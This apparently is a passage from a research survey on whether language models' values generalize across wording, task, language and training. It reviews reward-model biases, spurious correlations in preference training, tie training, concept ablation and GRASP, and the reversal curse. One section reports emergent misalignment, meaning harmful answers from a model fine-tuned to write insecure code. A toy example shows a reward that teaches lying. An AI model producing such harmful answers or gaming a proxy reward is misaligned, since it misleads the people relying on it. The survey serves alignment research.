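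Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided each version ten times. They departed from their usual choice in under 9% of decisions after rewording, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. The amount of rewording explained less than 0.3% of the variation in these departures. Reversing the ethical direction raised the departure rate to 23%.

That last figure also means that more than three quarters of the decisions stayed the same after the reversal. The patient's wishes may have influenced the models but been outweighed by other considerations in each case. Still, $S$ was small here and $C$ only moderate. The paraphrases also left the two options and the neutral text unchanged, so the models always had some familiar wording to rely on. Refusals can be less stable than these decisions, because they may depend on how a request is worded even after a model is trained to refuse.

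### Changing the task around the question

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, compared rewording a question with changing the task around it. They asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. The models chose while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task.

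They also paraphrased the prompts for one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording significantly changed the pattern of choices in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), while changing the task did so in 22 of 60 (37%). Chance alone would produce about 5% at the threshold they used, so rewording had little detectable effect. These percentages count statistical comparisons, not individual choices, and with 4,200 prompts per trait and context, even a small shift in choices could be significant.

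A second experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect by having the models choose between 50 outcomes, including gaining money, saving lives and giving an AI more computing power. The overall rankings barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but finer trade-offs changed more. The rate at which a model exchanged money for a human life varied across contexts by a median factor of 1.89. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in none of them when the task was a news article or a Reddit post, or when there was no task.

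### Short and long answers

Changing the length of the answer seems to matter even more. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of your hospitality. In the short format, the model picked an action, and the researchers inferred its values from the values each action served. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the most important, and they inferred its values from the order. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. Fine-tuned versions were modestly more consistent than the pretrained ones.

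A weak correlation can come from noisy measurement as well as from inconsistent values. Let $R$ be the reliability of a measure, meaning how well it correlates with a repeat of itself. Then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_{\text{short}} \, R_{\text{long}}}$$

If the two formats had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, for example, a model with identical values in both would show a correlation of only 0.55. OLMo's repeated long answers agreed poorly with one another, so noise was a problem for at least one of the five models. The two formats also measure different things. Choosing an action commits the model to one side, while a list of arguments can include both, and a writer may open with the most persuasive argument instead of the most important one.

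### How the three results fit together

The three studies changed different things. A paraphrase keeps the facts and the task the same. A request for a Reddit post introduces an imagined author and audience, and the model may choose what it expects such an author to choose. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. A request for a longer answer changes what the model has to produce and how researchers infer values from the answer. So a value can stay stable when the question is reworded and still vary with the task and the form of the answer.

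The same dependence on wording changes few decisions when a model is nearly certain and many when it is close to undecided, as with the refusal rates calculated earlier. In the main clinical experiment, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. A close call about which country has better vibes can change more easily. Trhlik and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same questions to compare paraphrase with context, but they made that comparison on only one model.

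### Preference training in one language

Translation is the most drastic form of rewording because it can replace every word of a request. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, used it to test how far preference training carries over. They took two Llama models that answered most harmful requests and trained them to refuse, using DPO with examples in different sets of European languages. The table shows how often the models still gave a harmful reply.

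| Training examples | 8B, average of 12 languages | 70B, average of 12 languages | 70B, English | 70B, Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 67.9% | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% | 0.05% | 19.8% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| All 12 languages | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.5% |

Training on 2,889 English pairs removed most harmful replies in all 12 languages, which a rule about English words could not have done. Krasnodębska and colleagues still conclude that English alone is not enough. The 70B model's results in Slovenian support this conclusion, but the 8B model did slightly better on average with English-only training than with training on all 12 languages. After English-only training, the 8B model gave harmful replies to only 2.1% of Slovenian requests, so unfamiliarity with Slovenian is unlikely to explain the 70B model's failure. The 12-language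 set was also 12 times as large, so the 70B model may have done better with it partly because it had more data.

What carried over is less certain. Every approved response in the training data was a refusal and every request in the main test was harmful, so a model that had learned to refuse requests in general would have scored as well as one that had learned a concept of harm. Both models were also built from versions that had learned to refuse, so the English examples may have restored refusals first learned in other languages.

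Translated test requests also tend to keep the structure and cultural assumptions of the original. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares literal translations with locally phrased requests in four African languages. It finds that the internal representation of refusal, which looked universal in earlier work, does not carry over reliably to the local phrasing.

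Most evidence on how the training method affects transfer between languages concerns skills rather than values. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), reasoning ability transferred better after RL than after SFT. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of RL in eleven languages, found that much of the improvement in one language transferred to the others, though less to Swahili and Telugu.

In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained a model in seven languages and tested it in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, again mostly on knowledge and comprehension. SFT on translated answers lowered its scores by 5 to 8 points, while DPO on its own answers raised them by less than a point. SFT on the best of the model's own answers left the scores within 0.3 points of the starting point. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from the translated answers rather than from imitation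 itself, much as the choice of training data explained a large part of SFT's failures in the games.

### How a reward model scores text

A reward model reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ together. Its last layer produces a vector $h(x,y)$ at the final token, and a list of weights $w$ turns that vector into a score:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Training adjusts both $w$ and the network that produces $h$. The vector $h$ carries information about meaning as well as tone, length, language and format, and the formula gives none of these priority.

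In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined what ten publicly available reward models favour. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary, up to 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, one gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and the other to "freedom".

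Replacing "greatest" with "best" left the scores highly correlated, so the models passed this small paraphrase test. Asking for the "worst" thing should roughly reverse the order of the answers, but it did so only in part. Many words scored badly on both questions, and some, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The scores also separated positive words more finely when the question was positive and, on average, negative words more finely when it was negative. Annotators usually pick the better response, not the worse one. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may make reward models less able to tell bad responses apart, which is a problem if the aim is to prevent harmful ones.

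Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Much of this pattern arises because positive words are more common in English. After controlling for how positive each word was, the researchers still found the effect in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The evidence that frequency itself raises scores is strong only for "worst".

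More worryingly, "homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring answers in one model, alongside fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in responses that annotators rejected as unsafe. If so, the penalty meant for hostility towards a group has attached partly to the group's name. One-word answers are very different from the paragraphs that reward models normally score, but the researchers found similar patterns in longer sequences.

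### What the reward model inherits

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with that model's representations. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced the contrast between "love" and "freedom" to this starting point. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good, such as the "greatest" thing, and half for something bad, such as the "worst". On the positive versions, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than reward models built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed on the negative versions. The underlying language models differed in the same way before instruction training.

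To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed only during the first third of training, while with 100,000 or more it largely disappeared. But a reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons, and two reward models from another team still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000. That team's method preserves more of the original language model, which may be the reason.

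These are leanings towards families of related words rather than single words. They also show that the base model's existing associations help determine the reward where the preference data does not fully determine it.

A reward model can also benefit from what it inherits from its base model. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model that was built on a multilingual language model but learned preferences only from English data. It picked the better of two responses 88.2% of the time across 23 languages, which it could not have done if its reward were attached only to English words.

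### Rewording the responses

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how wording affects reward. They took a small reward model that agreed with human preferences on 74% of comparisons and had a language model rewrite a sample of the responses in a different tone. Agreement fell to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the preferred response became less positive in tone, and by about 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

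Newer and larger reward models had the same weakness. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit that should not change which response is better. On the mathematics questions in a standard benchmark, every correct response put its answer in a box and every incorrect one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of a reward model they trained themselves by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary conversations and 11.8 points on safety questions.

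They then trained a second version to give a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ similar scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha \big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the human rating, which keeps the scores informative, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The drop in accuracy from paraphrasing shrank to 1.4 points on conversations and 3.9 on safety questions. But accuracy on the original safety questions also fell, from 84.6% to 78.9%, perhaps because the training data contained no safety examples. On general prompts, a language model judge preferred responses selected with the new reward model in up to 59% of comparisons.

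Average accuracy can hide contradictions. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) has reward models for robots score one recorded attempt under several wordings of the same goal. It counts the cases in which the attempt is scored as a failure under one wording and a success under another. The same count would be useful for responses that involve a value.

### What a word-bound reward can teach

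The RL objective given earlier has an exact solution, which shows how a reward changes the balance between two responses to the same prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The base model's leanings can affect the trained model through both $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the reward model that supplies $r$. If two responses get the same reward, the exponential equals one, and RL leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

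Suppose a reward model was meant to reward honesty about refurbished phones, but it gives a response one point for containing the word "refurbished" and no points for being true. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of each response containing the word rises by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to each response without it. The table applies this to invented starting probabilities for four messages about a refurbished phone.

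| Message to the buyer | Honest? | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This phone is refurbished." | Yes | 30% | 62% |
| "This phone had an earlier owner and a repair." | Yes | 30% | 8% |
| "This phone is not refurbished." | No | 10% | 21% |
| "This phone is new." | No | 30% | 8% |

Honest messages rise from 60% to 71%, so a simple test would show that training had worked. Training worked only because the policy already used the word more often in honest messages than in lies. The explicit lie doubles in frequency, and messages containing the word are still honest three times as often as they are dishonest.

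The formula treats each response separately, whereas real training changes parameters that all responses share. If most of the rewarded messages are honest, training might therefore strengthen the policy's concept of honesty and make it more honest even in messages that never use the word. A word-bound reward can contribute to a concept-bound value in this way if the policy already represents the concept and the word and concept usually coincide in its responses.

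But such a reward does not favour the honest message over the lie when both contain the word. Training longer or lowering $\beta$ only increases the pressure to use the word. DPO uses the same kind of comparisons and can teach the policy the same rule. To correct it, developers need comparisons in which the worse response contains the favoured word, such as "This phone is not refurbished" paired with the honest message about an earlier owner.

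## When a value and a surface feature always appear together

In real training data, the honest responses may also be the polite or long ones. In a confound-then-deconfound test, researchers create this situation on purpose. They show a model examples in which a value and another feature always appear together, then separate the two to see which one the model follows.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

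In Ashkinaze and colleagues' Deep Value Benchmark, a model must predict which of two AI agents a user will pick. The model first reads about the user's earlier choices. In each one, the agent the user picked had the same value and minor trait, while the agent the user turned down had a different value and the opposite trait. The final choice, which the model must predict, swaps the traits.

In one sample item, a user is choosing legal software. In all the examples, the user prefers agents that avoid harm and send frequent updates over agents that correct past errors and send few updates. The last question offers one agent that avoids harm but sends few updates and another that corrects errors and sends many. A model will predict that the user chooses the first agent if it follows the value, avoiding harm, and the second if it follows the surface trait, frequent updates.

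The benchmark covers 11 values. Six are duties described by the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and not harming others, and five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, such as tradition and security. GPT-4o suggested the traits, and the researchers used crowdworkers' ratings to help choose 20 pairs of opposites that seemed shallow, about equally appealing and widely applicable. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta each received about 12,000 questions. The table shows how often they followed the value. Random guessing would give 0.50.

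| Condition | Rate of following the value |
|---|---|
| All nine models | 0.30 |
| Highest-scoring model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.40 |
| Lowest-scoring model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 0.23 |
| User prefers tradition | 0.51 |
| User prefers universalism (everyone's welfare) | 0.42 |
| Fewest examples in the prompt | 0.31 |
| 40 examples in the prompt | 0.30 |
| Model writes a short rationale first | 0.25 |
| Prompt tells the model to follow underlying values | 0.33 |

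All nine models scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that writing a rationale lowered the rate because the rationales often mentioned the traits. They conclude that current models generalize shallow preferences instead of deep values.

### Whether following the trait is a mistake

That conclusion treats the value as the better guess, but the examples give no reason to prefer it. Suppose a model considers two explanations of the user's choices, one based on the value and one on the trait. Both predict every example perfectly, so by Bayes' rule

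$$\frac{P(\text{value} \mid n \text{ examples})}{P(\text{trait} \mid n \text{ examples})} = \frac{P(\text{value})}{P(\text{trait})} \times 1^n$$

The odds stay at their starting value however large $n$ is. Even a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from 40 examples, so the flat result is not evidence that the models failed to learn. The benchmark measures the assumption a model starts with. Ashkinaze and colleagues partly accept this. They describe their results as a test of the biases that models acquired in earlier training, and acknowledge that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable.

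Starting with the trait is defensible too. Someone choosing legal software may well care more about how often it interrupts them than about whether it puts avoiding harm ahead of correcting errors. Crowdworkers gave the candidate traits an average rating of only 0.34 on a scale from −2 (a deep value) to 2 (a shallow preference), although the researchers then dropped the candidates that seemed least shallow.

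The wording of the items may also favour the trait. The writing instructions banned naming the values but not the traits, so a trait can be easier to spot. In the sample item, some of the examples present frequent updates as a way to prevent problems. A model could treat them as evidence that the user wants updates because they prevent harm, and then predict the agent that sends many updates.

The result for explicit instructions is harder to dismiss, because a prompt that tells the model to put the user's underlying values above shallow preferences has an intended answer. Even with that prompt, the rate rose only to 0.33. The models could recognise the values, since they picked the matching agent 95% of the time when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them, in a separate check, which value the user preferred. They seem to struggle to work out from the examples which value the user holds. But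 the instruction doesn't specify which features count as values, and a model might take frequent updates as a sign that the user values openness.

It is also unclear how well people would do on the main test, which requires inferring the user's value from confounded choices. Crowdworkers picked the matching agent in 91% of cases when told the user's value, and they matched agents to their descriptions in 98%, but none of them took the main test. People might also score below chance on it, so a model's below-chance score does not show that it does worse than people.

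The benchmark has two further limits as evidence of what fine-tuning teaches. First, its traits, such as sending frequent updates, are things an agent does, whatever words describe them, and not surface features in the sense used here. The test therefore compares a moral concept with an everyday one and provides little evidence about attachment to words. Second, the models learned from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. They were predicting someone else's choices, which a model can do without sharing that person's values. The nine models also date from 2024 and 2025, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

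Ashkinaze and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning would change the result. Testing this would also require scoring the model before training. Liu and colleagues adapted an earlier score for their experiments on single values, and their measure would suit this comparison. If the model favours a value at rate $a$ before training and $a'$ after, the measure is $(a'-a)/(1-a)$, the share of the gap between $a$ and 1 that training has closed. A rise from 0.30 to 0.65 closes half the gap.

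### Why training has the same difficulty

Training can favour the surface feature even when both fit the data perfectly, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose developers want a model to prefer honest responses, and the honest responses in their data are also more formal. The model gives honesty a weight $w_v$ and formality a weight $w_s$. If one response leads the other by $d_v$ in honesty and $d_s$ in formality, the model prefers it with probability

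$$\sigma(w_v d_v + w_s d_s)$$

In every training pair, the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one on honesty and 2 points higher on formality. The gap in formality might be larger because formality shows in every sentence, while a lie may take up only one. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(w_v + 2w_s)$, where $w_v$ and $w_s$ are the weights on honesty and formality, and each step changes the weights by a positive multiple of $(1, 2)$. If the weights start at zero, they therefore stay in the ratio 1 to 2.

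Suppose the model now compares an honest, informal response with a dishonest, formal one. The honest response rates 1 higher on honesty and 2 lower on formality. With weights of 1 and 2, its score relative to the dishonest response is $1 \times 1 - 2 \times 2 = -3$, so the model prefers it only 5% of the time, even though the model chooses correctly 99% of the time on pairs like the training ones. Further training on pairs like the training ones scales up both weights and makes the model more confident in the wrong answer here.

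In general, the score in a conflict is a positive multiple of $d_v^2 - d_s^2$, so the larger lead determines the outcome, and the value would win if responses differed more in honesty than in formality. But a pretrained model represents some features more strongly than others, and a clear internal representation of honesty in effect increases $d_v$. This fits Yang and Park's finding that generalization depended on what pretraining had left in the activations.

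Pairs in which the chosen response is honest but *less* formal change the result. To get both kinds of pair right by a margin of at least 1, the weights must satisfy

$$w_v + 2w_s \ge 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_v - 2w_s \ge 1$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_v \ge 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_v = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. This is the maximum-margin solution, and it puts all the weight on honesty no matter how rare the new pairs are.

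Training approaches that solution slowly. If a share $p$ of the pairs are of the new kind, the weight on formality settles near $\tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. The weight on honesty keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table shows the weights for $p = 0.1$ and a step size of 1.

| Training steps | Weight on honesty | Weight on formality | Score of the honest response in a conflict |
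|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −1.10 |
| 9 | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.4 | 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3 | 0.55 | 12.2 |

Honesty overtakes formality at the ninth step. If only 1% of the pairs are the new kind, this takes more than a hundred steps. A few counterexamples that would be enough in theory may do little in practice, because fine-tuning is usually short. Random names in Sokoban helped for a similar reason.

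If developers can't find such pairs, they can try stating the intended rule. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes using a written description of the task as an extra training signal to choose between rules that fit the examples equally well.

### The same problem in fine-tuned models

DPO behaves much like the toy model. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that scores a response by adding up weighted features. DPO then amounts to fitting the formula above, and its first step changes each weight in proportion to how much higher the chosen responses score on that feature, on average, than the rejected ones. If the chosen responses are more formal on average, the model starts to learn formality from the first step. Moya and colleagues also prove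 that, as long as training changes the scores only slightly, more data of the same kind does not remove this reliance.

They found the same pattern in a small neural network, where the proof does not strictly apply. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the same team, reports that the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% when the researchers reversed the correlation, whether it trained on 2,000 or 128,000 pairs.

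Their experiment with a language model resembles the Deep Value Benchmark, but with fine-tuning. They used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when this correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it, and 64% when they reversed it.

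The irrelevant details lowered the model's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but the model still chose correctly more than half the time when they all favored the wrong hotel. If it had depended mainly on those details, it would have scored below 50%. One possible reason is that the model had already learned in pretraining that price and rating matter in a hotel. Choosing a hotel is not a moral question, however, and a model may have a weaker prior about which features make a response honest.

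Developers also create such correlations by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. About 250 of its training examples teach it to reject false premises in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to do so, but it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when the question had the same form. It had learned to reject premises based partly on how the question was phrased.

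Murray and colleagues then trained new versions of the model on different mixtures of examples. Removing some of the false-invention questions reduced the wrong denials, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. All the versions still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The added questions work like the counterexamples in the toy calculation, because they keep the phrasing but change the right response.

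In another case, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, with 85% of those uses in a single coding dataset. The model sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code. A developer reading individual examples would probably not notice the pattern, since each one looks reasonable by itself.

### Training on ties

Counterexamples work only for features that developers have thought of. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in irrelevant ways. The developers label one of the two as the winner at random. In the toy model, a tie has a lead of 0 in honesty and 2 in formality, so the gap between the two scores is $m = 2w_s$. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is

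$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest when $m = 0$. Ties therefore push the weight on formality towards zero and leave the weight on honesty alone. The developers need not know that formality is the problem, provided that some of the ties happen to differ in it.

In the hotel experiment, adding ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details raised accuracy when the correlation was reversed from 64% to 87%, without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. Ties that differed less raised it to 77%. According to the post, pairs in which the better response is worse on the misleading feature correct the model more per example than ties do, but developers can build such pairs only for features they can name and measure.

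In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of ties needed. They trained a model on the ordinary pairs, used it to score both responses in each of a large pool of ties, and kept the ties with the widest gap between the two scores. Since the responses in a tie are equally good, any gap must come from an irrelevant feature, and a tie with no gap would teach the model nothing.

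They tested this on the hotel task and on a second task that is closer to a value. In the second, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to prefer the safe response in pairs from a safety dataset, after inserting more emojis into most of the safe responses. They made each tie by pairing a safe response with a copy that had its emojis deleted. They then tested the model on pairs in which the safe response usually had fewer emojis. The table shows accuracy under the reversed correlation after training with 500 ties.

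| Task | Ties picked at random | Ties with the widest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Safe responses with emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The emoji result is less encouraging, because even with selected ties that targeted emojis directly, the model preferred the unsafe response in nearly a third of pairs, although emojis have no bearing on safety. A larger model might do better.

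The method also needs pairs of responses that are equally good. Deleting emojis doesn't change the content, but making a refusal warmer may change how much it helps the user, and a judge biased towards warm responses may not notice. In that case, one response in the "tie" is better than the other, and the random labels weaken the value along with the surface feature.

### Blocking a feature inside the model

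When developers cannot change the data, they can try to stop the model from using the unwanted feature. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), researchers look for directions in the model's activations that represent concepts, and decide which of them the model should not rely on. During training, they remove the part of each activation $h$ that lies along such a direction $u$, a vector of length 1:

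$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

The model then has to fit the examples by other means. CAFT has worked even when a misleading feature predicted the answer in every training example. In one such task, a model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically and ignore the gender stereotype of a profession. In some tasks of this kind, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% when the misleading feature pointed to the wrong answer. It failed on a task that required separating two related grammatical concepts, because the researchers found it hard to isolate a direction for each. Honesty and tact may be just as hard to separate.

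Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, developed a method called GRASP that doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted concept. They first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how each weight matrix changes. From each change they extract the strongest single pattern, written as $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. They then discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the start, subtracting that pattern from every gradient $g$:

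$$g' = g - \langle g, uv^\top \rangle\, uv^\top$$

The new model can still use whatever the original represented along this pattern, but it cannot learn to rely on it more.

The comparison of GRASP with CAFT used a model trained to write insecure code, a task that also causes emergent misalignment. The aim was for the model to learn the coding task without behaving badly elsewhere. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to general questions, excluding incoherent answers, and how often it wrote vulnerable code as intended.

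| Training | Harmful answers | Coding task learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, better version at reducing harm | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, other version | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

In another test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a small model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. The probability of a right-leaning answer to questions about other political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.40 with GRASP. Both methods made the model's financial advice worse, lowering its quality score from 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

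GRASP relies on the assumption that the strongest pattern in the weight changes is the unwanted one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds when the task is varied, because the weight changes from learning the task are then spread over many patterns, while a political slant or a malicious tone makes every example push the weights in the same direction. But a value such as honesty is meant to do the same. In the toy calculation, ordinary training moves the weights only along $(1, 2)$, so blocking that direction would stop the model from learning either honesty or formality.

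## The reversal curse, and whether it applies to values

A misleading feature such as formality only accompanies a value, but a name is harder to separate from what the value is about, because the training examples have to use some name for it. If a model learns to avoid a company under one name, will it also avoid that company under another? The best-studied problem of this kind, the reversal curse, concerns facts. A model that learns in fine-tuning that a certain person directed a certain film often cannot say who directed the film.

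### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the failure in *The Reversal Curse* with fictitious celebrities, who were absent from the pretraining data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences that paired invented names with invented descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The table shows how often GPT-3 then answered new questions correctly.

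| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data, so it had not even partly learned the reverse. When the researchers put the statement in the prompt instead, even the smallest version of GPT-3 reversed it almost every time, so the failure lay in what fine-tuning had stored.

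Berglund and colleagues also looked for the reversal curse in facts from pretraining. When they asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because the pairs were ones GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, which biases the comparison in that direction's favor, and because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

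### Why the reverse stays unlearned

Let $A$ be the name and $B$ the description. Leaving out the word "is", the next-token loss on "A is B" has two parts:

$$-\log P(A) \;-\; \log P(B \mid A)$$

The first part rewards the model for predicting the name at the start of a document, and the second for predicting the description after the name. The reverse question depends on $P(A \mid B)$, which appears in neither. By Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)/P(B)$, so a system that calculated $P(A \mid B)$ from the other probabilities would improve in both directions at once. A language model instead gets its answer by running its network on the text of $B$, so the reverse answer improves only if training changes that computation. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update stores information about $B$ in the model's representation of $A$. The loss on this sentence does not depend on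 predicting $A$ from $B$, so the update need not store information about $A$ in the representation of $B$.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove a version of this for a network with one layer. In their model, each name in a question adds some weight to each possible answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the weight that "Alice" adds to "Bob". The answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the weight that "Bob" adds to "Alice", but after training, "Bob" adds the same weight to every wife's name in the data.

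They also found that sentences with no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", can change this result. A simplified example with one couple shows why. In the matrix below, the columns are the person in the question (Alice, then Bob) and the rows are the answer (Alice, then Bob):

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fact about the husband fixes the lower left entry at 1, and the sentences about names fix the two diagonal entries. No sentence fixes $x$, the weight that Bob gives to Alice. But gradient descent in this network favours matrices with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be small for simple patterns. Here the norm is

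$$\lVert M \rVert_* = \sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\,|1 - x|}$$

which is 2.24 at $x = 0$ and falls to its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$. The reverse fact has become the cheapest way to complete the pattern. The word "wife" or "name" in the question then settles which of the two answers wins. Without the extra sentences, the diagonal entries are free as well, and the cheapest solution sets them and $x$ to zero.

The remedy works less well in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples, and it answered about half of the reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary training. The plain sentences about names had no effect on reversal, so the researchers had to use sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. Success also depended on a surface feature of the names, their length in tokens, and fell from nearly 100% when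 each name was a single token to 10% when names had three.

### Remedies, and what they change inside a model

The most direct remedy is reverse training, which repeats the training text with the order of its parts reversed. This supplies the missing direction but can distort the statistics of the language. Other remedies change the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method based on this difference in training raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. The curse therefore comes from learning to predict text in one order and is not a general limit of neural networks.

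The order of name and description in the training sentence also matters. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the same fictitious celebrities and added multiple-choice questions to the tests. After training with the name first, the models produced the name from the description at most 4% of the time, but picked it out of four options 65% to 78% of the time. After training with the description first, they produced the name 85% to 94% of the time, but did no better than chance at picking it from the options.

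To find out why, the researchers told the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The models usually started with one of the names in the options and tried to recall a fact about it, which works if the training text put names before descriptions and fails otherwise. Lin, Fu and colleagues take the models' success on multiple choice as a sign that they understand that the name and the description belong to the same person. But this success need not involve any reversal, because a model that sees four names can recall the facts about each in the order it learned them.

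Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the reversal curse to how models represent concepts. They trained small networks on facts about entities that had no names, only one learned vector each. After seeing many other facts in both directions, the networks reversed new ones well. Their mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 would mean that the correct answer always ranked first. Reversal becomes difficult when the entities have names, and Wang and Sun propose two reasons for this.

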